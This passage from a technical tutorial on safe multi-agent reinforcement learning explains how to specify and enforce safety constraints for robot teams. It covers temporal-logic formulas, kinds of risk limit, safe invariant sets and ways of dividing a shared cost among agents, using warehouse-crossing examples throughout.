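while a cost on the whole joint action has the form C(s, a¹, …, aⁿ).

Own-action costs cannot single out a simultaneous entry. Suppose both robots are at the edge of the crossing, and the designers want the two costs to add up to 1 for (enter, enter) and to 0 for the other three joint actions. Whatever costs they choose, the totals for (enter, enter) and (wait, wait) have the same sum as the totals for (enter, wait) and (wait, enter), because both sums contain the same four numbers. The designers want the first sum to be 1 and the second to be 0, so no choice of own-action costs can work.

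With own-action costs, the robots therefore incur the cost a step later, once both are in the crossing. This usually works because robots take several steps to drive through. It fails if the simulator ends the episode at the moment of collision, because there is no later step in which to apply the cost.

A cost based only on the current state can also fail when the state doesn't record the hazard. Suppose robot A is in cell 1 of a narrow aisle, robot B is in cell 2, and each moves into the other's cell. They collide on the way, but a check for two robots in one cell misses it because they are in different cells before and after the move. A cost on each robot's own action can't catch it either, because A's move into cell 2 is safe if B moves on to cell 3. The designers can penalize the joint action directly or add each robot's previous position to the state.

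Own-action costs do have an advantage in training. As long as all the policies change only slightly at each update, each agent can estimate how its own change affects its costs without knowing the others' new policies. Joint-action costs need a component with access to all the actions, which is easy to arrange in a simulator.

The code may compute something narrower than the definition allows, so both are worth checking. Wang and colleagues define their cost on the joint action, but their software calculates each agent's share from a description of what that agent currently observes. A robot hidden from an agent by a shelf would not affect that agent's share.

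### Formulas about the order of events

To forbid the pattern in which A shuttles back and forth while B never gets a turn, the designers need a language for sequences. The usual choice is *linear temporal logic* (LTL). It combines true-or-false statements such as a, "A is in the crossing", with the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and with operators for time:

- ○p: p is true at the next step;
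- □p: p is true at every step from now on;
- ◇p: p is true now or at some later step;
- p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step until then.

The rule against double entry is written □¬(a ∧ b), meaning that a and b are never both true. If w stands for "A is waiting", then □(w → ◇a) requires that whenever A is waiting, it eventually gets a turn.

A rule about taking turns needs a little more. Let e_A and e_B mean that A or B enters at this step, and w_B that B is waiting. The formula

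□((e_A ∧ w_B) → ○(¬e_A W e_B))

requires that, if A enters while B waits, A does not enter again until B has entered. (W is a weaker "until", which also holds if B never enters.)

A learner that bases its actions on the current state can't use this directly, because whether A may enter depends on the past. The remedy is to translate the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the events one by one and remembers just enough of them:

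| Memory | Event | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | A enters while B waits | B is owed a turn |
| B is owed a turn | B enters | Nothing owed |
| B is owed a turn | A enters and B does not | Violated |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

Any other event leaves the memory unchanged. The designers add the memory to the state and assign a cost of 1 when it changes to "violated". This turns a rule about history into an ordinary cost, and the same automaton can also be used to build a shield. However, adding the memory enlarges the state space. Before a violation, the memory for each such rule can take two values, so ten independent rules multiply the number of states by 1,024.

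*HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the logic for finite runs, in which ○p is false at the last step. Under that version, the team breaks the turn-taking formula if A enters at the last step while B waits, although the automaton above records no violation. Similarly, a robot that reaches the crossing just before the end breaks "every wait ends in a turn" only because the episode ends before its turn.

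An LTL formula is either true or false of a run and contains no probabilities. To specify probabilities, designers can use a related logic called probabilistic computation tree logic. In the master's project *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhao (2022) gives the example of checking whether the probability of reaching an unsafe area within ten steps is below 5%. The project extends a method to several agents. The method learns a policy from expert behaviour and checks it against such a property.

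### Measuring how close it was

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) replaces the true-or-false statements with measurements and puts time limits on the operators. Each formula has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For a statement such as d > 0, the robustness is d. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

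Let d_A and d_B be the robots' distances from the nearest edge of the crossing, in metres, with negative values inside it. At most one robot is inside during the first five seconds if

□[0,5] (d_A > 0 or d_B > 0),

which has the robustness

ρ = min over t of max(d_A(t), d_B(t)).

Suppose the crossing is 3 m wide, A drives through at 1.5 m/s and B at 1 m/s, and the robots are small enough to treat as points. The table shows two runs that are identical except that B arrives a second earlier in the second.

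| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_A in both runs | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| d_B, first run | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Larger value, first run | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | **0.4** | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| d_B, second run | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Larger value, second run | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | **−0.5** | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The first run satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.4 m, and the second violates it by 0.5 m. A cost of 0 or 1 would also separate the two runs, but it would be 0 for every safe run, even one that nearly violated the formula. Robustness falls as a run gets closer to a violation, so it can warn the learner before one happens.

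The margin is only as accurate as the measurements used to compute it. In the first run, A leaves the crossing at 3.33 seconds and B enters at 3.40. The true margin at that moment is about 0.04 m, a tenth of the margin computed from the one-second samples.

The minimum also discards information. In the second run, the robustness is A's −0.5 at three seconds. It would have been the same if B had been 5 cm further back at that moment, so a learner would get no credit for the improvement. If the designers add the two-minute waiting limit with an "and", the minimum compares metres with seconds. They have to rescale the measurements first, because a margin of 0.4 m will nearly always be the smaller number, even when a 20-second margin on the waiting time is more worrying.

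### Requirements that compare several runs

LTL and STL judge one run at a time. Some requirements concern the whole collection of runs that a team can produce. For example, the designers might want B to have a safe way through whatever A does. *HyperLTL*, an extension of LTL, can express this by naming several runs:

∀τ₁ ∃τ₂ □¬(a in τ₁ ∧ b in τ₂).

For every run τ₁ of A, there must be some run τ₂ of B such that A and B are never in the crossing at the same time. Such requirements are called *hyperproperties*.

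No LTL formula is equivalent to the requirement above. A team satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so a team that satisfies the formula still does after some of its runs are deleted. But deleting runs can break the requirement, because a deleted run may have been B's only safe way through.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues' method, HyPOLE, trains agents on such formulas. In their example, a firefighting drone and a medical drone must stay less than three cells apart until the first one reaches its target. Each drone has two sampled runs. One of the medical drone's runs meets this condition when paired with either of the firefighter's, so the "for every … there is" version holds with probability 1. If every run of one drone must meet the condition with every run of the other, one of the four pairings fails and the probability drops to 0.75.

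For training, HyPOLE replaces "there is" with a learned function that produces the second agent's run from the first agent's. During execution, the second agent can't observe the first agent's whole run, so a neural network predicts it from the second agent's own observations. The agents receive the robustness of the formula as their reward. The theoretical guarantees assume that the network's predictions are accurate.

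A formula that requires "for every run of A, there is a safe run of B" can hold even when the robots often collide. Suppose A always enters the crossing at second 2, while B enters at second 2 half the time and at second 10 otherwise. The formula holds because B can enter at second 10, yet the robots collide half the time. "There is" is enough only if B reliably chooses a run that is safe with A's. When the designers aren't sure of that, they should require "for every" on both sides.

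Most of HyPOLE's published results come from battles in the video game StarCraft II, where the formulas describe tactics. On one hard map, a formula for holding a narrow passage raised the median win rate from under 5% to about 60%. In a firefighting task, one of the algorithms converged after 500,000 steps instead of 800,000 when it used the "there is" version of a formula. These results show that formulas can guide a team's learning, but win rates are weak evidence about safety. HyPOLE also handles only discrete actions, so it can't be used for continuous steering.

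### Starting from an English sentence

Writing formulas takes expertise, and rules change. Dong, Zhu and colleagues report in *From Text to Trajectory* that earlier methods that accepted constraints in natural language typically still needed a hand-made cost function for each constraint. Wang and colleagues' method, SMALL, calculates the cost from the text of the constraint.

A language model first condenses the rule into one plain sentence. A second model turns the sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers train this model on triplets of rules, so that two rules about the same thing end up close together and an unrelated one ends up far away. A hand-written program describes each agent's observations in words, and the same model embeds the description. Finally, a small language model reads the rule and the description and answers whether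 the agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent i is

ĉᵢ = vᵢ × max(0, similarity),

where vᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the similarity is 0.8, the agent pays 0.8 when the answer is yes and nothing when it is no. The similarity measures how relevant the situation is to the rule, which is different from how severe the violation is. A light touch and a violent crash could cost the same if their descriptions are alike.

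LaMaSafe tests such methods in three settings: a grid with lava, water and grass; simulated robots that move among obstacles; and a motorway with five learning cars, five other cars and four rules from the UK Highway Code. The table gives results for two four-legged robots on the easiest obstacle course. HAPPO, the underlying training algorithm, received the embedded rule but no cost signal for breaking it.

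| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL, random numbers in place of the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no question | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL without the hand-written descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |

SMALL cut violations by about three quarters with a small loss of reward. This reduction disappeared with the random numbers, so the content of the rule mattered. Without the yes-or-no question, agents were penalized in any situation that resembled the rule and became too cautious to do the task well.

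The evidence on joint hazards is weaker than it appears, because the cost in this environment counts contacts with hazard zones on the floor. A robot can avoid those on its own, so these rows don't show whether SMALL keeps robots away from each other. Wang and colleagues explain the cost in a 2024 version of the paper, which contains the same figures for SMALL and for the last two rows. They acknowledge that LaMaSafe mostly covers local and pairwise rules, and that the safety they achieved is empirical, with no formal guarantee.

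### Learning the rule from behaviour

Sometimes experts follow a rule that nobody can state. *Inverse constraint learning* is an attempt to infer the rule from recordings of their behavior. For example, if a human driver stops at an empty-looking stretch of floor when driving on would have been faster, something probably forbids driving on. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent could learn such constraints without a model of its environment, and that the constraints could transfer to agents with different bodies or rewards.

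*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes the process as a game. One player trains a policy that earns as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The other looks for a cost c that charges this policy more than it charges the expert. The game is over when no available cost satisfies

J(π, c) > J(π_expert, c),

where J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π. One danger is a degenerate answer, such as forbidding everything that the expert didn't happen to do. Recordings of several tasks that share one constraint make this less likely, because the expert goes to different places in each.

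Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, extended the idea to teams, with costs that can depend on the joint action and a budget of zero. Their method also has to estimate the experts' rewards. In one test, three simulated experts crossed a 9 × 9 grid while avoiding obstacles and each other, a task with more than 387 million combinations of states and joint actions. Four learners had 10 to 40 recordings each and shared estimates but not data. They inferred no false constraints and broke the true ones in 1–2% of episodes, but missed 18% of the true constraints. Liu and Zhu explain that the missed constraints forbade actions the experts would rarely have taken anyway.

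Recordings of experts can reveal a rule only where the experts had a reason to break it, which is a serious limitation for rare joint hazards. If human drivers always let the fast lane go first out of habit, the recordings may never show two drivers who wanted to use the crossing at the same time. A team of robots with other priorities may encounter that situation almost immediately.

The learner also needs features that can express the hazard. Liu and Zhu assume that the cost is a weighted sum of features that the designers supply. In a second test, with two simulated drones, each feature appears to stand for one drone being in one part of the map. The learners reproduced the flights well, with 97% reaching their doors without a collision. But a sum of such features can't express "both drones in the same doorway", for the same reason that own-action costs can't express (enter, enter). The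 designers have to suspect that a hazard is joint, and supply a feature for it, before the data can confirm it. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023), a follow-up, handles recordings that arrive one after another.

Experts may also follow different rules. If one driver keeps left from habit, a learner that assumes all experts follow the same rules may infer that driving elsewhere is prohibited. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that sorts mixed recordings by expert and learns a separate constraint for each. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, instead separate the constraints that all the experts share from each expert's preferences.

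Robots can learn one another's constraints while they work. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider robots whose planned actions pass through a safety filter. Because the filter's structure is known, an observer can infer a robot's constraint from its filtered action. The researchers proved that these estimates converge under certain conditions and tested the method on four-legged robots. It could help when one robot can see an obstacle that another can't, but it only spreads constraints that at least one robot already has.

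People can also label recorded runs as safe or unsafe and train a classifier to supply the cost. Rarity is a problem here too, because if 1% of encounters are double entries, 1,000 labelled encounters contain about ten examples of the hazard.

### When the specification is wrong

A precise specification can still be wrong. The most dangerous fault is a *proxy* that misses the hazard, because training looks like a success. Speed limits are common proxies. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two or four agents each control some of the joints of a single simulated body, whose speed has to stay below a threshold such as 2.522. That is a convenient test of an algorithm, but in the warehouse two robots can obey a speed limit while they are both in the crossing. Similarly, a sensor that registers only a robot's front wheels misses the load behind them, which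 may still be in the way. The cost falls below its budget and the reward rises, but neither curve shows the collisions. The designers can find them only by recording something that the agents were not trained on, such as contact forces.

Learned costs can fail in the same way. In the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compared SMALL with methods that had access to the true cost. SMALL usually did about as well or slightly worse, but occasionally did better. Wang and colleagues suspect that its cost model had wrongly accepted some risky actions, such as moving close to a hazard zone. An unexpectedly good reward is therefore a reason to check the specification.

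A threshold that makes the task impossible is easier to notice. Suppose the designers require robots to stay 3 m apart, but neighbouring loading bays are 2 m apart, so two robots can never unload at them at the same time. In training, the robots may learn to stay parked, which keeps both cost and reward close to zero. Or they may keep working, and the cost stays above its budget. An algorithm that adjusts its penalty automatically will then keep raising it indefinitely.

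A bad training schedule can make an achievable specification look unachievable. When Ritz and colleagues applied all their penalties from the start, six agents obeyed the emergency signal but failed to finish within the 50-step limit. When they instead started with some of the penalties and added the rest halfway through training, the agents finished in time with few violations. Adding penalties gradually is therefore a useful check before relaxing a limit, but it isn't conclusive, because with eight agents it disrupted two of the three algorithms they tried.

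The third fault is a label that the agents cannot observe. Suppose a tall shelf hides B from A, and B is in the crossing 20% of the time. If entering earns a reward of 1 and a double entry carries a penalty P, entering is worth 1 − 0.2P on average. A should therefore never enter if P is above 5 and always enter if P is below 5, in which case one entry in five is a double entry. If double entries are instead limited to 5% of encounters, A can do no better than enter at random one time in four. The turn-taking automaton has the same weakness if A cannot tell that B is owed a turn.

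In training, this fault shows up as a trade-off between safety and task performance that more experience doesn't improve, or as a policy that switches between acting recklessly and hardly acting as the penalty changes. To confirm it, the designers can train a second version of the team that observes the full state. If that version stays within the limit and still does the task, the robots need a better sensor or a message from B, and changing the penalty won't help.

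Finally, part of the specification may be missing. Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of a StarCraft formula that encouraged agents to shoot, and the win rate fell almost to zero. That omission was obvious because it removed the goal, but omitting a safety condition might have left the win rate unchanged or even raised it.

Designers can test the specification with little effort before training agents on it. They can write down a few short runs for which they know the right answer, such as the two runs in the table, two robots swapping cells, and a robot whose load still blocks the crossing. If the specification accepts a run that it should reject, they can correct it before the agents learn to exploit the mistake.

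## Choosing how strict the limit is

Even when the cost function registers every violation correctly, the designers have to decide how much violation to allow. Suppose a team of agents crashes in 1 of 200 episodes, and each crash has a cost of 1. The team's expected cost is 0.005 per episode, so it meets a limit of 0.01 on expected cost but fails a limit that forbids a crash in any state.

### Five kinds of limit

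In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, C is the total cost of an episode, and F is the set of forbidden states. The designers choose the budget d and the probability δ. The applications come from Kushwaha and colleagues, except those for the peak limit.

| Limit | Formula | What it permits | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[ Σₜ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d | Costly episodes, if cheap ones offset them | Energy use, machine wear, communication load |
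| Chance | P(sₜ is in F for some t) ≤ δ | Violations of any length in a share δ of episodes | Crash landings, falls, blackouts |
| Peak | E[ maxₜ cₜ ] ≤ d | Any number of violations, if the worst is usually mild | Contact force, excess speed |
| Tail risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Some episodes above d, if the worst ones average no more than d | Investment losses, stock shortages |
| Every state | cₜ = 0 for every t, with probability 1 | No violations | Collisions, drug doses, motor torque |

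CVaR stands for *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes. If q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed, then

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

For α = 0.1, this is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

To see how the limits differ, suppose that a double entry at the warehouse crossing costs 1 for each step it lasts, and compare three teams over 200 episodes each:

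| Violations in 200 episodes | Mean total | Episodes with a violation | Mean peak | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, lasting 1 step | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| One, lasting 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 5 |
| 100, each lasting 1 step, in separate episodes | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

All three teams fail an every-state limit. The two worse teams have the same mean total, although one has a single long violation and the other has a short one in every second episode. A chance limit distinguishes those two teams, but it counts the long violation the same as the 1-step one. The mean peak equals the chance of a violation here because the cost is always 0 or 1, but it becomes useful when the cost measures severity. For example, ten bumps at 20 newtons and one blow at 200 newtons both total 200 newtons, but their peaks are 20 and 200.

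Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst tenth is 100. They also tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with one agent and a budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these agents also exceeded the budget on average, so comparing mean cost with the budget would have identified them as unsafe. The exception was CPO, the single-agent method that Gu and colleagues extended to teams. On one task its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

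### How the limits relate

Meeting one limit sometimes guarantees another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the chance of entering F at least once is never more than the expected number of steps in F. If the team spends 0.01 steps there on average, without discounting, the chance of any violation is at most 1%. But keeping the chance of a violation to 1% doesn't guarantee an average of 0.01 steps or fewer, as the team with the 100-step violation shows. Designers who care only about whether a violation happens can count only the first one in each episode, which makes the expected count equal to the chance of a violation.

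Training agents directly on the chance of a hazardous outcome can be difficult because each episode shows only whether one occurred. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that learning tended to stall when they tried this, and they used a cost at every step instead.

The peak can also be written as a sum over steps. The method in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) stores the highest cost so far and counts only increases above it. Costs of 2, 5, 3 and 7 give increases of 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the peak of 7. An algorithm designed to limit totals can then limit the peak. SafeDiSTL uses a similar running maximum for shared constraints. But a limit on the expected peak still allows violations after deployment, as *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) acknowledges. The 2024 method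 aims to bound the peak with high probability instead.

Designers can also cap the total damage in every episode instead of the average across episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two in a small example. Each time the agent goes left, it gets a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of damage, and the episode ends when it goes right. With damage capped at 5 in every episode, the best policy is to go left exactly five times. With average damage capped at 5, the best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of damage, but under the average cap about one episode in six ends with 10 or more.

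If the agent keeps track of how much of an episode cap remains, the cap becomes a limit on each step, so an agent with 2 units left may not take an action that would use 3. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this approach treats all violations as equally bad. An agent that has already exceeded the cap may therefore learn little about how to do less damage.

Violations can also cancel out within an episode. If the limit is an average speed of 2 m/s, a step at 1 m/s makes up for a step at 3 m/s. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) avoids this by counting only the excess at each step, which is 1 m/s for the fast step and 0 for the slow one.

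### Hazards that come late

Discounting makes a limit weaker as the episode goes on. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so a limit of 0.01 allows such a crash in one episode out of five. Agents can also lower their discounted crash count by crashing later, without becoming any safer.

The same problem affects limits on how often violations occur. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a frequency into a discounted budget by dividing it by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, a limit of one dangerous step in ten becomes a budget of 0.1/0.01 = 10. This assumes that violations occur evenly over time. A team could commit no violations for 230 steps, then violate the specification at every later step, and its discounted cost would be about 9.9, which is within the budget.

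The simplest remedy is not to discount costs, but Mestres and colleagues found that discounting worked better in practice and derived a correction. If T is the last step of the episode, a discounted budget of δγᵀ keeps the chance of any violation at or below δ. For a 1% chance over 300 steps, the budget is about 0.0005. This is cautious because it treats every violation as if it came at the last step. If all of a team's crashes happened at the first step, the budget would allow a crash in only about one in 2,000 episodes.

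### Adding up risk over agents

A team can face a large risk even when each agent's risk is small. If ten agents each break a rule in 1% of episodes, independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Without independence, the chance can be anywhere from 1%, if all ten break the rule in the same episodes, to 10%, if no two ever break it in the same episode. To guarantee at most 1% for the team without knowing how the violations coincide, the designers would have to limit each agent to 0.1%.

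This arithmetic applies to rules that an agent can break alone. A collision between robots appears in the records of at least two of them, so adding up the records counts it at least twice. If each of ten robots is in a collision in 1% of episodes, the team has a collision in at most 5% of episodes.

Counting by pairs avoids the duplication, but ten robots form 45 pairs. If each pair may collide in 1% of episodes, collisions could occur in up to 45% of episodes across the team. A limit that is adequate for two robots can be far too loose for a fleet, which is a good reason to set the team's limit first.

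### States that are safe but doomed

A team can be in a state that breaks no rule and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. The robot that was 1 m from the crossing and needed 2 m to stop was in such a state.

Suppose car B is travelling at 20 m/s behind car A, which is travelling at 10 m/s. Neither can steer out of the way, and both can brake at 5 m/s². A car at speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 40 m for B and 10 m for A. If A brakes as hard as it can, B must start at least 30 m behind to avoid hitting it. At a gap of 20 m the cars have not yet collided, but if A brakes that hard, B will hit it whatever B does.

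To identify such states, the designers choose a function h(x) that is negative when state x violates the specification. Here h is the gap between the cars. The *safety value function* of a joint policy π is the lowest value that h reaches from x onwards when the agents follow π:

V(x) = minₜ h(xₜ), starting from x₀ = x.

The states where V(x) is at least 0 form a *controlled invariant set*, meaning that the agents can stay in it forever if they act suitably. With a 20 m gap and both cars braking, V is 20 − 30 = −10, so that state is outside the set. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) draws the same distinction between the safe set, where the constraints hold now, and the largest feasible set inside it, where the agents can keep them satisfied.

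A learner can estimate V one step at a time, because V(x) is the smaller of h(x) and the value of the next state. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, multiply that minimum by a discount factor, which ensures that repeated updates converge. The sign of V stays the same, so the set does too, but the margin is lost. If the cars stay apart forever, the discounted value is 0 whether the gap is 1 m or 100 m, so a small error in a learned estimate could misclassify the state. Li and Azizan mention other versions that preserve some of the margin by adding a term for the current h(x).

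The set also depends on what the designers assume about the other agents:

| What car A does | Gap that B needs | V at a gap of 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s² | 30 m | −10 m |
| Stays at 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| Speeds up at 2.5 m/s² | 6.7 m | 13.3 m |

If A and B are on the same team, the designers can train A not to brake hard when B is close, so a gap of 20 m is acceptable. If a stranger is driving A, the designers should assume hard braking. Li and Azizan compute the set of safe states for a team whose members all follow a joint safety policy. Cooperation makes this set larger, but the safety guarantee fails when one member stops cooperating.

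The assumptions also have to be compatible. Two robots approaching the crossing can each conclude that its own state is safe because the other will brake. If both drive on, soon neither can stop in time. Li and Azizan therefore define an agent's safe actions relative to what all the others are doing at that step. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) gives each agent its own estimate of the worst future violation, based on what that agent can observe.

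Finding the largest possible set of safe states is usually impractical for a big team. Li and Azizan improve one robot's policy at a time, so five robots with six actions each need 30 checks per state instead of 7,776. The search stops when no robot can improve the result alone, so it may miss states that would be safe if several robots changed their policies together. They treat those states as unsafe, which may reduce the team's reward.

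Their method also assumes that the current state and the joint action fully determine the next state. If B's brakes can fail, even once in a million stops, no gap is large enough to guarantee that B avoids a slower car. An every-state guarantee therefore holds only within a model of what can happen. For failures outside the model, the designers need a chance limit as well.

### Safety during learning and after it

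Whether the agents have to meet the limit while they are still learning depends mainly on where they learn. If they learn in a simulator or offline from existing recordings, only the finished policy has to be safe. Robots that learn in a working warehouse have to be safe from the first step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as other examples. Agents that keep learning after release also have to be safe while they learn, even if they were first trained in a simulator.

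"Safe during learning" can mean several things. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes three ways of counting violations. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the agents' policies in three successive episodes have expected costs of 0, 0.03 and 0. The most lenient count adds up the differences from the budget, which are −0.01, 0.02 and −0.01. They sum to zero, so there is no violation. Counting only the excess gives 0.02. The strictest standard requires every episode's policy to be within the budget, and the second episode's policy is not.

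To meet the strictest standard, the agents need a safe policy to start from. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an algorithm can meet this standard with high probability if the designers supply a policy that stays strictly below the budget. In the warehouse, that could be a policy that parks every robot but one. If such a policy exists but nobody knows what it is, the guarantee is only that the total violation stays below a fixed bound, however long training lasts. In earlier results, the total could grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes could bring ten times as much violation.

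"Zero violation" in these proofs means that the *expected* cost stays within the budget, so agents can still crash while they learn. The proofs also assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. No policy can cost less than zero, so the proofs don't apply to a budget of zero. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a similar assumption.

Estimating the cost accurately can also take a lot of data. Mestres and colleagues proved that a policy that starts safe stays close to its limit throughout training, with high probability, if each update uses enough runs. For a cost between 0 and 1, an estimation error of 0.01, and 99% confidence over 100 updates, their formula requires at least 212,000 runs per update. They acknowledge that their simulated experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone did not meet this requirement, though the drone still kept a low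 violation rate throughout training.

### Setting the budget

The designers can derive the limit from the losses the operator will accept. Suppose the warehouse operator will accept one damaged robot in ten years, the warehouse runs for 8,000 hours a year, and each episode lasts one hour. If one double entry in fifty causes damage, the operator can tolerate 50 double entries in 80,000 episodes, or a chance of about 0.06% per episode. Injuries need a separate and much lower limit. The calculation depends on the one-in-fifty figure, which will be too low if the trained robots drive faster than the robots the engineers used to estimate it.

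Benchmark budgets are a poor guide to how strict a limit should be. In the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, the budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The simulated walking and running robots can therefore exceed the speed limit for an average of 25 steps per episode. Such a figure makes algorithms easier to compare, but nobody based it on how much harm is tolerable.

When the budget is zero, the choice between limits matters little. Costs can't be negative, so their average can be zero only if there are no violations, with or without discounting. The remaining question is how much of the task the agents can still do.

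Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually lower the reward, but the size of the loss varies widely. On a simulated running robot, Tetteh and Fleming's controller had no violations and an average return of 2,868, while a standard method had an average return of 3,255 and an average cost of 308. In a navigation task with many hazards, however, tightening the limit brought the return close to zero, and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still more than five times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming observed that they could control the worst episodes only where agents could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high in reward.

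Cautious assumptions about other agents can also reduce performance. Suppose cars 5 m long follow one another at 20 m/s, with the same brakes as before and a reaction time of half a second. If the car in front can at worst brake hard, a gap of 10 m is enough, and a lane can carry 4,800 cars an hour. If it might stop instantly, each car needs a gap of 50 m, and the lane can carry only about 1,300.

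In a team, how much reward a strict limit sacrifices also depends on how well the agents coordinate. For the two identical cars at the junction, lowering the allowed collision rate from 1% to 0.01% cuts the average reward from 0.2 to 0.02, and at zero neither car ever moves. A rule for which car goes first would avoid this loss. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a lower level of control to enforce hard constraints and a higher level to learn coordination. They report nearly perfect safety rates with competitive task performance. If a limit seems to reduce reward too much, designers should therefore check whether the agents have any way to agree on who goes first before relaxing it.

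## Dividing a shared limit among the agents

A limit on the whole team does not specify which agent should change its behaviour. When two robots collide or a road becomes overloaded, designers can measure the total violation, but several agents contributed to it. An *attribution* is a rule that divides a shared violation among the agents.

The simplest attribution penalizes every agent equally. *SafeDiSTL* illustrates the problem with this using three robots that push one large load across a warehouse. To get the load past an obstacle, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three push forwards and the load hits the obstacle, an equal penalty discourages all of them from pushing forwards, including the two that should continue. If all three then stop or push sideways, the load avoids the obstacle but gets no closer to its destination.

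Charging every robot equally is correct on average. Robots explore at random, so collisions will be a little rarer in the episodes where the right robot happened to push sideways, and with enough data each robot can learn its own effect from the shared cost. But the cost also reflects whatever the other robots tried in the same episodes, which adds noise. A good attribution removes some of that noise, so the robots need less data.

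### Charging agents for their influence

SafeDiSTL charges each agent in proportion to how strongly its action affects the violation. The specification is a formula in signal temporal logic that requires certain margins, such as the load's clearance from each obstacle, to stay positive for the whole episode. The calculation has five steps:

1. After each time step t, find the smallest margin. If it is negative, its size is the current violation.
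2. Let the increment Δₜ be the amount by which this step raised the worst violation so far.
3. For each agent i, calculate the sensitivity zᵢₜ. This is the size of the derivative of the formula's robustness with respect to the agent's action at step t, assuming that all the other actions stay the same.
4. Turn the sensitivities into weights that add up to 1: wᵢₜ = zᵢₜ / Σⱼ zⱼₜ. If every sensitivity is zero, use equal weights.
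5. Charge agent i a cost of N × Δₜ × wᵢₜ, where N is the number of agents.

Suppose the load moves from 0.1 m to 0.3 m inside its required clearance, so Δ = 0.2, and the robots' weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first robot is assigned 3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the others are assigned 0.18 and 0.06. The average is 0.2, which equals Δ. With equal weights, each robot would be assigned 0.2.

The exact robustness depends only on the worst moment of the episode, so for the third step the method uses a smooth approximation that also depends on near-worst moments. It then works backwards through the simulator from the margin to the actions that affected it. This requires a differentiable simulator, which is hard to provide for tasks in which objects often touch. The alternative is to change an action slightly and simulate the rest of the episode again. For three robots with two-dimensional actions,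 that means at least six extra simulations for every step at which the violation grows.

Dividing the cost doesn't relax the limit, because the algorithm compares the undivided cost with the team's budget when it adjusts the penalty. Limits that apply to one robot, such as keeping its distance from a wall, have separate costs and budgets.

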